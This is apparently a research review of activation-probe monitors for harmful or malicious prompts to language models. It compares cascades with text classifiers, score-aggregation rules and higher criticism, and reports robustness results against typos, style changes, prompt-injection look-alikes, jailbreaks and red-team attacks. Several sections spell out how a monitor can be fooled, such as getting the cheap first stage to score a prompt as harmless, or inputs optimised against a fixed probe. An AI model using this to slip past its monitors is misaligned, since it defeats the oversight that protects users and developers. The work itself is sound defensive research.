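$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

A harmless text with one extremely high peak can still cause a false alarm, because a score above $\tau_2$ never gets a second check.

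To find good thresholds, the researchers first send every text to the language model. They then move texts at the two ends of the probe's score range to the probe, starting with those where the switch adds the least error per language-model call saved. Some switches reduce the error because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so the cascade can make fewer errors than either one alone.

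In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a cascade in which the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the language model alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%). An appendix to the paper gives the share of deferred cases as about 3%. They also report that a cascade can beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more cases to the language model eventually made the results worse.

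The two monitors have different strengths. The probe flagged 6.71% of short harmless questions that resemble attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09%. But Gemini missed 13.51% of the attacks that became malicious over several turns, about half the probe's miss rate. Each missed 8.58% of short attacks, though these could be the same attacks or entirely different ones.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, and the cascade may not be better than the language model alone, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The error bars also measure different things. The probe's show how much the result might change with another 100 random starting points, while the language model's reflect the limited number of test cases. To combine them, the researchers treated the cascade's error as a weighted average of the two parts' errors, but such an average can never be lower than both.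 They also used the test results to choose the best amount of deferral, which slightly favours the cascade.

### A second stage can cancel a correct alarm

A specialised probe can outperform a text monitor, so it is less clear that the text monitor should make the final decision. Measured by whole conversations instead of passages, the probe of Alfano and colleagues detected 94.1% of harmful cases and the text monitor, Kimi K3, detected 92.6%, with false alarms limited to 5%. With a 1% limit, the probe detected 80.2% and Kimi K3 detected 64.9%.

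In one artificial conversation, a user asked an AI agent to destroy a company's billing records and described this as a routine step in shutting down an account. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's response, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. A cascade that left the final decision to Kimi K3 would have overruled the probe's correct flags.

The text monitor, Kimi K3, did better on single requests at low false-alarm rates. At the 1% setting, the probe detected 67.6% of harmful cybersecurity requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected 57.6% but flagged only 0.13% of harmless ones. All three text monitors in the study also flagged fewer harmless coding sessions than the probe, though they scored each session as a whole instead of continuously.

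The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on about a million labelled passages, while the text monitors were general-purpose models following a prompt. A fine-tuned classifier like the one in Anthropic's system might have done better. But neither kind of monitor was best at everything, so a weighted score from both seems safer than letting either one decide alone.

### The second stage reads only what the probe escalates

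In a cascade, the classifier never runs on a harmful text that the probe misses. If the probe escalates 90% of harmful texts, the whole system can catch at most 90%, even with a perfect classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that cascades may open up new attacks for this reason, since an attacker who gets the weaker first stage to score a prompt as clearly harmless avoids the stronger second stage.

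This matters especially for peak-based monitors. An ensemble is meant to help when the probe loses its peaks, but in a cascade the classifier can't compensate for a peak that has fallen below the escalation threshold. In Anthropic's system, the classifier contributes 45% of the final score, but only after the probe has escalated the exchange.

The low escalation threshold offers some protection because a peak has to fall further before the classifier is left out. If the probe's scores for harmless conversations follow a bell curve, an escalation threshold that 5.5% of them exceed lies 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, while a threshold for a probe working alone that 0.05% exceed lies 3.3 above it. A probe working alone would miss a harmful conversation that scores 4 standard deviations above the mean if its score fell by 0.7, but the score would have to fall by 2.4 before the conversation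 was no longer escalated. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, in which case these figures would differ.

For the same reason, good results on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that the improvement from adding a first stage might not last if attackers can easily find prompts that reliably fail to trigger it. The attacks they used came from people who were targeting other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes.

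### Running monitors in parallel or checking a sample

The direct remedy is to run both monitors on every conversation, so that the classifier can flag a conversation even if the probe's score is very low. An option that uses less compute is to keep the cascade and also send the classifier a random sample of the conversations that the probe did not flag.

The table compares these options for a million conversations a day, 100 of which are harmful. It assumes that the probe escalates 5.5% of all conversations, including 90 of the harmful ones. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful conversations it processes and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Its errors are independent of the probe's, and its decision is final.

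| Arrangement | Conversations the classifier reads | Harmful ones caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 55,000 | 81 | 55 |
| Cascade plus a 1% random sample | 64,450 | 81.1 | 64 |
| Classifier on everything | 1,000,000 | 90 | 1,000 |

Running the classifier on every conversation catches nine more harmful ones, but it requires 945,000 additional checks and raises about 945 more false alarms. If the classifier tends to miss the same harmful conversations as the probe, it catches fewer than nine.

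For Anthropic's system, the increase in computation would be large but perhaps not prohibitive. The probe uses almost no computation, so having the classifier read all traffic instead of 5.5% would multiply the total by about 18 if escalated exchanges are of typical length. Cunningham and colleagues say the classifier uses a third as much computation as the exchange classifier, which implies a factor of about 14 instead. Either way, the system would need roughly 50–65% of the computation of the last generation, which also checked every conversation.

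A random sample adds only 17% to the classifier's work, but it catches almost none of the missed conversations on any given day. It is more useful for discovering kinds of requests the probe misses. If someone repeats such a request in 100 conversations, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and with 300 conversations the chance is 95%. The developer can then retrain the probe or lower the escalation threshold.

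Some developers already add separate checks to their cascades. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own use of its models. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic to evaluate the system.

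Someone still has to review what such a check flags. With the numbers in the table, a 1% sample produces about nine false alarms a day and one genuine case every eleven days.

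## How many tokens must lose their peaks before the alarm fails

Goldberg and colleagues' results favour an alarm that a single very high score can set off, while He and colleagues train their probe to need several. This choice affects how many token scores must fall before a monitor misses a text it used to catch. That number can be calculated for any given list of scores.

### Two texts and three rules

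In this invented example, two harmful texts have 20 tokens each. In text P, two tokens score 8. In text Q, eight tokens score 5. All other tokens score 0. The table compares the texts under three rules, each with its own threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Result for P | Tokens that must fall to 0 in P | Result for Q | Tokens that must fall to 0 in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
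| Mean | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Average of the top four | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

All three rules catch both texts. If one of P's high tokens falls to 0, the mean drops to 0.4 and the top-four average to 2, so both alarms fail. The maximum stays at 8 because the other high token also scores 8. Another high token can replace a lost peak in the same way for each of the maxima in Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe.

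One formula covers all three rules. Suppose $m$ tokens score $h$, the rest score 0, and the rule averages the $K$ highest scores and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$ below $h$. The number of tokens that must fall to 0 is

$$k = m - \left\lfloor \frac{K\tau}{h} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The maximum has $K = 1$, and the mean has $K$ equal to the length of the text. The subtracted term is the number of high tokens that the rule allows without raising an alarm. For the maximum it is zero.

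That allowance is useful when a harmless text contains a stray peak. If one token scores 6 and the other 19 score 0, the mean is 0.3 and the top-four average is 1.5, so only the maximum raises a false alarm. At these thresholds, the maximum is the easiest rule to trigger as well as the hardest to silence.

The allowance matters most when few tokens score high. It halves the number of tokens that must fall for P, from 2 to 1, but lowers it only from 8 to 6 for Q. With 40 tokens at 5, 38 would have to fall under the top-four rule and all 40 under the maximum. Whichever rule the monitor uses, the alarm is most at risk of failing on texts with few tokens above the threshold.

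The comparison also makes the maximum look better than it is, because the maximum raises a false alarm that the other rules avoid. Suppose the developer sets each threshold as low as possible without flagging the harmless text: 6 for the maximum, 0.3 for the mean and 1.5 for the top-four average. Two tokens in P must now lose their peaks before the alarm fails under any of the rules. In Q, seven must lose their peaks under the mean and the top-four average, but the maximum never flags the text because no token scores above 6. This supports He and colleagues' case for requiring agreement, at least where harmless peaks occur singly.

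Adding another harmless text can change this result. If the developer must also allow for a harmless text in which ten tokens score 1, the mean's threshold has to rise to 0.5, and the mean-based alarm again fails on P when a single token loses its peak. The threshold for the top-four average can stay the same, because that text's top-four average is only 1.

### A small drop in every score

The alarm can fail even if the scores stay above 0. The next table uses the original thresholds again and shows how far the scores of a text's high tokens must drop for the alarm to fail, if they all drop by the same amount.

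| Rule | Drop that silences P | Drop that silences Q |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 3.5 |
| Average of the top four | 2 | 2 |

Under the maximum, eight tokens in Text Q must change before the alarm fails. But each clears the threshold by only 1 point, so a small drop in all the scores is enough to stop the alarm. Text P has only two high tokens, but both can lose nearly 4 points and stay above the threshold. A monitor can therefore have many tokens above the threshold and still be fragile if something lowers all of its scores together.

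### Two to four tokens on average

Real texts may resemble P more than Q. Goldberg and colleagues usually got the best results with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of relevant tokens exceed. At that threshold, a text with 40 relevant tokens has an average of two to four above it, and a ten-token request has an average of one at most.

Individual texts can differ a lot from this average, because the percentage is for the pooled tokens of all texts. If each of the 40 tokens had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 13% of texts would have no such token and 27% would have exactly one. At 10%, the figures would be 1.5% and 7%. Tokens in the same text probably tend to score high or low together, which would make the counts vary more from text to text.

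### Length eats into the margin

Even without dilution, longer texts leave less room between a harmful peak and the threshold. The maximum of $N$ independent scores from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is roughly

$$\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The formula gives about 3.0 for 100 tokens and 5.3 for a million, a little above the exact averages of about 2.5 and 4.9. A threshold at the typical maximum would flag about half of all harmless texts, so a working monitor needs a higher one.

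The table gives the threshold at which 0.1% of harmless texts would set off a false alarm. Its example is an invented harmful passage whose five highest token scores are 4.5, 5.0, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.5.

| Tokens in the text | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ | Threshold for 0.1% false alarms | Harmful tokens above it | Margin of the highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4 | 1.7 |
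| 10,000 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The passage sets off the alarm at every length, so the miss rate alone would show no change. But in the longest text, the alarm depends on one token that exceeds the threshold by half a point.

The threshold rises slowly here because extreme values are very rare under a bell curve. The loss would be greater if large scores were more common. With an exponential distribution, for example, the typical maximum grows in proportion to $\ln N$, so it triples between 100 and a million tokens. A developer who uses a single threshold for all lengths also loses margin on short texts, which don't need such a high threshold. Separate thresholds for short and long texts would avoid that.

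### When a few faint signals are enough

Statisticians were studying a similar problem long before activation monitors existed. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) asked how to tell whether a small fraction of many measurements is slightly raised, without knowing which ones. Their examples included early signs of a bioweapon attack and covert signals hidden in a few radio frequencies.

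In token terms, every score in a harmless text of $n$ tokens follows a standard bell curve. In a harmful text, a fraction $n^{-\beta}$ of the tokens has scores raised by an average of $\mu = \sqrt{2r \ln n}$. A larger $\beta$ means fewer raised tokens, and a larger $r$ means a stronger signal. As $n$ grows, the best possible test detects the signal reliably if $r$ exceeds

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\ (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

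and no test can detect it below that. The maximum needs $r$ to exceed $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ over the whole range. It therefore matches the best test when $\beta$ is at least 3/4, which means no more than about 6 raised tokens in a text of 1,000 or 32 in a million. With more raised tokens, other tests can detect fainter signals. The table applies the formulas to a million tokens. They are exact only in the limit of infinite length, so the numbers are a rough guide.

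| Raised tokens in a million | Rise needed by the best test | Rise needed by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Donoho and Jin showed that a statistic called higher criticism reaches the best possible limit across the whole range, even when the number of raised scores and the size of the increase are unknown. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey's story about a young researcher who was proud of 11 significant results among 250 tests, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average at the 5% level.

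Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many levels. It gives each token a p-value, which is the share of harmless tokens that score at least as high, and sorts these from smallest to largest as $p_{(1)}, p_{(2)}, \dots$. It then computes

$$HC = \max_{i}\; \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

where $i$ usually runs up to half the tokens. At each level, the numerator measures how many more tokens score that high than chance would produce, and the denominator scales this by the usual variation.

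Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and 26 of them score above 2.3, a level that about 1% of harmless tokens exceed. A harmless text would have about 10 such tokens, and the excess of 16, divided by a standard deviation of 3.1, is 5.1. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations in which a slightly modified version of the higher criticism statistic exceeded 5.03 in only 0.1% of cases without a signal. With 5.03 as the threshold, the text would set off an alarm even if no token came near 4.8, the score needed to set off an alarm based on the maximum. If 40 tokens scored above 2.3, 15 would have to fall below it before the count at that level no longer raised the alarm.

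In the same simulations, length had almost no effect on the threshold for 0.1% false alarms, which was 5.03 with 1,000 scores and 4.98 with 125,000. This would help a monitor for very long prompts, because the threshold for a maximum keeps rising as length increases.

In another simulation, Donoho and Jin raised 1,000 of a million scores by about 2. Higher criticism separated these samples well from samples without a signal. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the maximum would catch only about 4% of the samples with a signal, and the mean about 15%. Counting the scores above 3.5 would catch about 90%, but a developer would have to pick that cutoff in advance.

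For faint signals, the best level to look at is $2\mu$, twice the average rise, rather than the level where raised scores are most common, because harmless scores become rare faster than raised ones as the level increases. If a concept's tokens averaged 1.5 standard deviations above unrelated tokens, the best level would be 3, and only about 7% of the concept's tokens would exceed it. This is within the 5–10% that Goldberg and colleagues found. The match may be a coincidence, since their scores had a long upper tail rather than a uniform shift, and they used a maximum rather than a count.

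### Lone peaks and the price of counting

Without the modification to higher criticism, the 26 moderately high tokens in a text like P would not raise the alarm. In the original formula, the one or two smallest p-values can produce very large results by chance, so with 1,000 scores the threshold must be about 30 to keep false alarms at 0.1%. A single token above roughly 4.7 would still raise the alarm, almost the same cutoff as for the maximum.

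The modified version skips all p-values below $1/n$. This allows the lower threshold of 5.03, but with 1,000 tokens an alarm then requires at least seven high tokens, so a text with two extreme peaks and nothing else would pass. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of text would need to run a maximum alongside higher criticism and split the permitted false alarms between them.

The theoretical advantage can also require impractically large samples. For one very faint signal, Donoho and Jin calculated an expected value of 1.64 at a million scores, below the threshold of roughly 2.29. At ten billion scores, the expected value was 2.29, but the threshold for that size was 2.50.

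### Neighbouring tokens repeat each other

Donoho and Jin assumed that the scores are independent, but token scores are not. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) examined detectors of AI-written text, which also score each token, and found that neighbouring scores tended to be similar, though less so near the beginning of a text. Those scores measured each token's probability under a model rather than harmful intent. Probe scores are likely to be linked in a similar way, because the activations of neighbouring tokens also depend on nearly the same earlier text.

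Dependence between scores matters more when it extends over longer distances. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, found that short-range dependence has no major effect in very large samples. But under strong dependence, higher criticism behaves as if the data consisted of large blocks, with a single value repeated throughout each block. The maximum is less sensitive than higher criticism when scores are independent but more robust when they are dependent.

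Shorter blocks can still matter at realistic lengths. If the 1,000 scores in the earlier example came in identical blocks of five, the count of high tokens would vary more than twice as much by chance. Accounting for this would reduce the result from 5.1 to about 2.3, far too low to trigger an alarm.

Smoothing makes the scores more dependent on each other. Two neighbouring 16-token windows share 15 tokens, so if one has a high average, the other probably does too. The eight highest windows in He and colleagues' method could all come from a stretch of 23 tokens. Nine of those tokens would be in every window, so a fall in any one of their scores would lower all eight averages. Eight overlapping windows therefore protect against lost peaks much less than eight separate passages would.

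### Higher criticism and language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of higher criticism on a probe's token scores. The closest precedent is *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023), which used higher criticism to find false statements, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", from a model's activations, without training on labelled false examples. But its method computed a p-value for each number in a sentence's activation and searched for an unusual group of sentences and numbers, so it didn't combine evidence across the tokens of one text.

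In a test set where 10% of the sentences were false, one version applied to the model OPT found 61% of the false sentences, and 45% of the sentences it flagged were false. At the same layer, a classifier trained on 1,739 false statements about other topics found 74% of the false sentences, and 33% of the sentences it flagged were false. The two methods were therefore roughly comparable, although results varied considerably between layers.

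Researchers have applied higher criticism to tokens to detect watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) studies texts in which editing has left the pattern in only some of the tokens. Such texts resemble a harmful text that has lost some of its peaks. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) also tests higher criticism and finds that its theoretical advantage may appear only slowly as texts get longer.

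The method suits watermarks better than probes because a watermark's design determines how unmarked tokens should score. For a probe, a developer would have to estimate p-values from a large sample of harmless text and set the threshold on whole texts to account for dependence between tokens.

### Counting tokens and measuring the margin

A miss rate treats P and Q as equally well detected. A developer can tell them apart by recording two more numbers for every harmful test text that sets off the alarm. For a monitor that uses the maximum, they are

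$$R = \#\{t : z_t > \tau\}, \qquad M = \max_t z_t - \tau$$

$R$ is the number of tokens that score above the threshold, and $M$ is how far the highest score exceeds it. With the original thresholds, P has $R = 2$ and $M = 4$, while Q has $R = 8$ and $M = 1$. For other rules, the developer can replace the highest scores one by one with a typical harmless value until the alarm fails. In a separate test, the developer can lower all the high scores together until it fails. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of harmless token scores makes margins comparable across probes.

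The distribution of $R$ is more informative than its average. A monitor with four tokens above the threshold in every text has the same average as a monitor with one in half the texts and seven in the rest. But if the highest-scoring token in each text falls below the threshold, the first monitor still detects every text, while the second misses half. It is therefore useful to report the share of detected texts with only one token above the threshold, preferably by text length.

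Because neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information, a developer should also count separate passages, for example by grouping high-scoring tokens within 16 positions of each other into one passage. All of this uses token scores that the monitor has already computed, so it requires no new test texts.

$R$ counts scores, but one change to a text can move many scores at once because each activation depends on the tokens before it. If a text has eight tokens above the threshold, far fewer than eight changes may therefore be enough to make the alarm fail.

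## What typos, changes of style and deliberate attacks do to the monitors

Typing errors have little effect on monitors that check for high scores anywhere in a text. With about three errors per message, their detection fell by less than half a percentage point, compared with 12 points for a probe that read only the last token. Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 42% of those that a language model had written to get past safeguards. An attacker who studied that probe might evade it even more often.

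Activations can change slightly even when the text stays the same, depending on how many requests the hardware handles at once and how precisely it rounds numbers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that this noise changed fewer than one in a thousand of the probes' verdicts on prompts. While the model generates a reply, the same noise can change which word it produces, so the probe is then applied to different text. Almost all the changed verdicts came from such cases.

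### A typo mostly affects its own token

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far a typo moves the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 100 ordinary prompts. The activation of the mistyped token kept roughly the same length but turned by 43–56° on average. This is a large shift, since the final activations of two different prompts were only 34.6° apart in Llama. About ten tokens later, the shift had usually shrunk to less than 15% of its original size.

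If an activation $x$ turns by an angle $\theta$ without changing length, a linear probe's score can change by at most

$$|z' - z| \le 2\,\|w\|\,\|x\|\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

where $\|w\|$ and $\|x\|$ are the lengths of the probe's weight list and the activation. For a turn of 50°, the limit is 0.85 times $\|w\|\|x\|$. For 7.5°, which is 15% of that turn, it is 0.13 times. The actual change may be much smaller, because only movement along the probe's own direction affects the score.

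A typo in a peak token could therefore remove that peak, but it should barely affect a peak ten tokens later. Peaks in separate passages protect a monitor better against typos than the same number of peaks side by side. Typos do more damage when they are close together. Two typos about two tokens apart moved the activations after them about 1.6 times as far as a single typo did.

### Which monitors withstand typos

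David and colleagues then tested five monitors on Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. The monitors had to separate malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful help, from ordinary ones. One version of the test added an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, mostly near the end. A much harsher version put a typo in every second word.

The typos rarely obscured the meaning. In a separate check on 594 pairs of replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the models had treated the altered prompt as the same request 94.6% of the time.

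The table shows how many percentage points of detection each monitor lost at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Tokens it reads | Loss with a few errors near the end | Loss with a typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Last one | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear probe, mean | Last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
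| MultiMax | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The last-token probe's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, although its AUROC fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%. The researchers had already reset the threshold to keep false alarms at 1% on the altered texts, so recalibration can't recover the loss. A more complex classifier applied to the same token didn't help either, since it lost 12.5 points.

Most malicious prompts kept their score under the last-token probe, but for one in twenty the score fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under MultiMax, scores barely fell even for the one in twenty prompts with the largest drops.

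These results are encouraging for peak-based monitors. A last-token probe and a maximum both depend on very few tokens, but the maximum can use another high-scoring token when a typo spoils one. The mean over all tokens did best when a few tokens changed and worst when half did. Attention and MultiMax can give damaged tokens little or no influence, whereas the mean includes them all.

The 3.9-point loss also gives a rough idea of how many peaks the texts had. Suppose each peak has a 50% chance of being hit by a typo, and a hit always destroys it. The chance that a text loses its alarm is then 50% with one peak, 6% with four and 3% with five, so a loss of 3.9 points would fit four or five separate peaks per text. It would also fit fewer peaks that often survive a typo. The calculation also assumes that the alarm fails all at once, which isn't true of MultiMax because it adds up ten maxima.

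However, the typos fell on words regardless of their scores. Someone who targeted the words the monitor relies on could do more damage with fewer changes.

### Training on typos or moving the readout

A developer who wants to keep a last-token probe can train it on texts with typos. David and colleagues added random combinations of errors to the training texts. On messages with a few errors, the retrained probe detected 93.8% of malicious prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, up from 85.4% before retraining. It detected 97.5% on clean text, a gap of 3.7 points. Some of the gap remained even when messages had only one kind of error, which the probe had seen in training.

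Moving the readout to the end of a fixed text worked better. The model processes this text, which is about 30 tokens long, after the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end. Most of a typo's effect has faded by then, and the gap between clean and altered messages was only 0.6 points. After the readout, the system discards the extra text and the model answers the original message. The extra step took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71–135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

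Both results come from datasets that the probe had also seen in training. When the researchers left a dataset out of training and tested on it, the probe performed much worse, even without typos. On the seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and ordinary prompts, the last-token probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Moving the readout raised this to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the unmodified probe. These averages are hard to interpret because a probe that detects almost nothing in a dataset can't get much worse. Still, they suggest that unfamiliar text reduces detection more than typos do.

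Monitors that read every token also did worse on unfamiliar text. On the same seven datasets, the average AUROC was 91.8% for attention and 87.9% for MultiMax. Even if peaks survive typos, they may be missing or appear in the wrong texts when the source of the texts changes.

### New writing styles

A change of style alters the whole text, so it can lower every token's score at once. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 99.8% on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style changed. According to an online summary of the paper, the average AUROC across eight styles, including Shakespearean, childlike and sarcastic, was 75.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 48.5% for the largest, which is no better than guessing.

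Training on varied styles largely solved this problem. The retrained probes averaged 97.9–98.3% AUROC on styles they had not seen in training. The activations therefore still contained usable evidence of deception in the new styles, and the original probes failed because their training data was too uniform.

An AUROC of 98% doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught only 56.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The style-trained probes might do better, since they were applied to different models and data, but we can't tell from their AUROC alone.

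The style study provides little evidence about peak tokens because, according to the summary, its probes read only the last token of the reply. It found that evidence of deception was spread over several weak features, and that a probe restricted to one dimension reached an AUROC of only 61–80%. But these features are directions within one activation, not tokens, so a probe could combine several of them and still produce a single high peak. It is still unknown whether changes of style remove such peaks or only move them to other words.

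### Harmless examples that resemble attacks

Variety in the harmless training texts matters too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other points in the attacked conversations. A classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 91–98%, so a probe can do well on this test without detecting injections.

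The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and with harmless text in the attack's formatting. Across six models, the standard probes flagged 41–80% of the moments without an injection and 92–98% of the harmless texts. Adding such examples to the training data and making some other changes cut these rates to 4–27% and 3–16%.

Each kind of example mainly corrected its own kind of error. With only the injection-free moments added, the median probe still flagged 89% of the look-alikes. With all the additions, the median probe also flagged fewer harmless instructions to human readers (33%, down from 85%), although no probe had trained on such instructions.

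In applications not seen in training, the new probe caught a median of only 58% of attacks without special formatting at the default threshold, while the standard probe caught 95%. The new probe was better at separating these attacks from injection-free moments, with an AUROC of 85% compared with 78%, but its scores were lower overall. Retraining can therefore improve a probe's ranking of attacks and still make the monitor miss more of them if the developer keeps the old threshold.

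These probes also read a single token, so their results don't show how the retraining would affect peaks. Their errors still suggest caution, because if a probe has learned to recognise an attack's formatting, its highest scores may depend on that formatting, and an attack without it may produce no peak.

### Known jailbreaks and automated red-teaming

Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors for cyberattack requests on two sets of deliberate attacks. One contained 17,108 prompts using publicly known jailbreaks. The other contained 431 cases from automated red-teaming, in which a language model searches for ways past the safeguards. An automated judge checked that the answers to these cases were still harmful.

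The table shows the miss rates on both sets, along with the false-positive rates on harmless cybersecurity questions and on ordinary short prompts.

| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team cases missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% | 1.05% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 16.78% | 1.01% |
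| Attention | 2.40% | 43.39% | 10.07% | 0.3% |
| Rolling attention, read by window averages | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% | 0.7% |
| Rolling attention, read by peaks | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax | 5.17% | 44.78% | 4.70% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% | 0.3% |

Known jailbreaks seem to leave the peaks largely intact. The mean probe missed 70% of these jailbreaks, but the same kind of probe missed only 3% when scored by its highest moving average. As on long texts, averaging over the whole text had diluted the evidence. Some of the improvement came from flagging text more readily, since the moving-average version also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. But rolling attention missed even fewer jailbreaks and flagged only 11% of those conversations.

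The red-team cases were much harder. Rolling attention missed 183 of the 431 cases when it used window averages and 99 when it used the highest single-token scores. Window averages probably missed more because many of these cases still contained a few high-scoring tokens, but no run of ten that scored high together. That would support Goldberg and colleagues' view that isolated peaks are reliable evidence, and it would count against requiring neighbouring tokens to agree.

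The extra detections came with nearly twice as many false alarms on harmless security questions, although false alarms on ordinary short prompts didn't rise. Monitors that flagged more harmless security questions generally missed fewer red-team cases. Reading peaks may therefore have made the probe more sensitive to the subject of cybersecurity rather than better at recognising harmful intent.

Window averages also did better than peaks when the peaks were read at the stricter thresholds from the earlier version of the analysis. At those thresholds, rolling attention read by peaks flagged 6.04% of harmless security questions and missed 53.13% of the red-team cases. Read by window averages at the usual threshold, it flagged a similar share of the questions, 6.71%, but missed only 42.46% of the cases.

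On ordinary short prompts, however, reading peaks gave fewer misses and slightly fewer false alarms at the usual thresholds. This could be a clear improvement for a general chatbot, where few users ask about security. For a company whose customers are security professionals, it might just replace missed attacks with false alarms. The two readouts may also come from different training runs, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

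The MultiMax probe missed 44.78% of the red-team cases, even though it relies on peaks and used maxima in training as well. It also flagged the fewest security questions in the table. How readily a monitor flags text in its subject area seems to matter at least as much here as whether it uses peaks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text and doesn't use token scores, missed 20.65% of the cases, only ten cases fewer than the probe that relies on peak tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. Lost peaks can't explain Gemini's misses, so the intent in many of the cases must have been disguised well enough to mislead a reader of the text too. The miss rates don't show whether Gemini and the probe missed the same cases.

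### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

All the monitors in this comparison faced the same attacks. Such a static test measures how well a monitor handles existing attacks. In an adaptive test, the attackers tailor their inputs to the monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker has knowledge of the monitor. Someone who keeps rewording a request because the model refuses it is adapting to the model, but not necessarily to the monitor.

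*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports good results on static attacks but does not treat them as proof of security, noting that inputs optimised against a fixed probe have defeated probe-based defences.

A high AUROC offers little protection against deliberate attacks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) explains that a detector can rank a fixed collection of texts well, but an attacker needs only one harmful text that scores below the threshold. Even if a probe ranks 99% of pairs of harmful and harmless texts correctly, the attacker can look for an input from the remaining 1% or one that isn't in any test set.

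Similarly, we can't tell from a low miss rate per prompt how often a persistent attacker would succeed or how soon the developer would notice. Rolling attention missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 2.41% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Those attempts would also set off about 49 alarms, so a developer who tracks alarms by account could step in long before the fiftieth.

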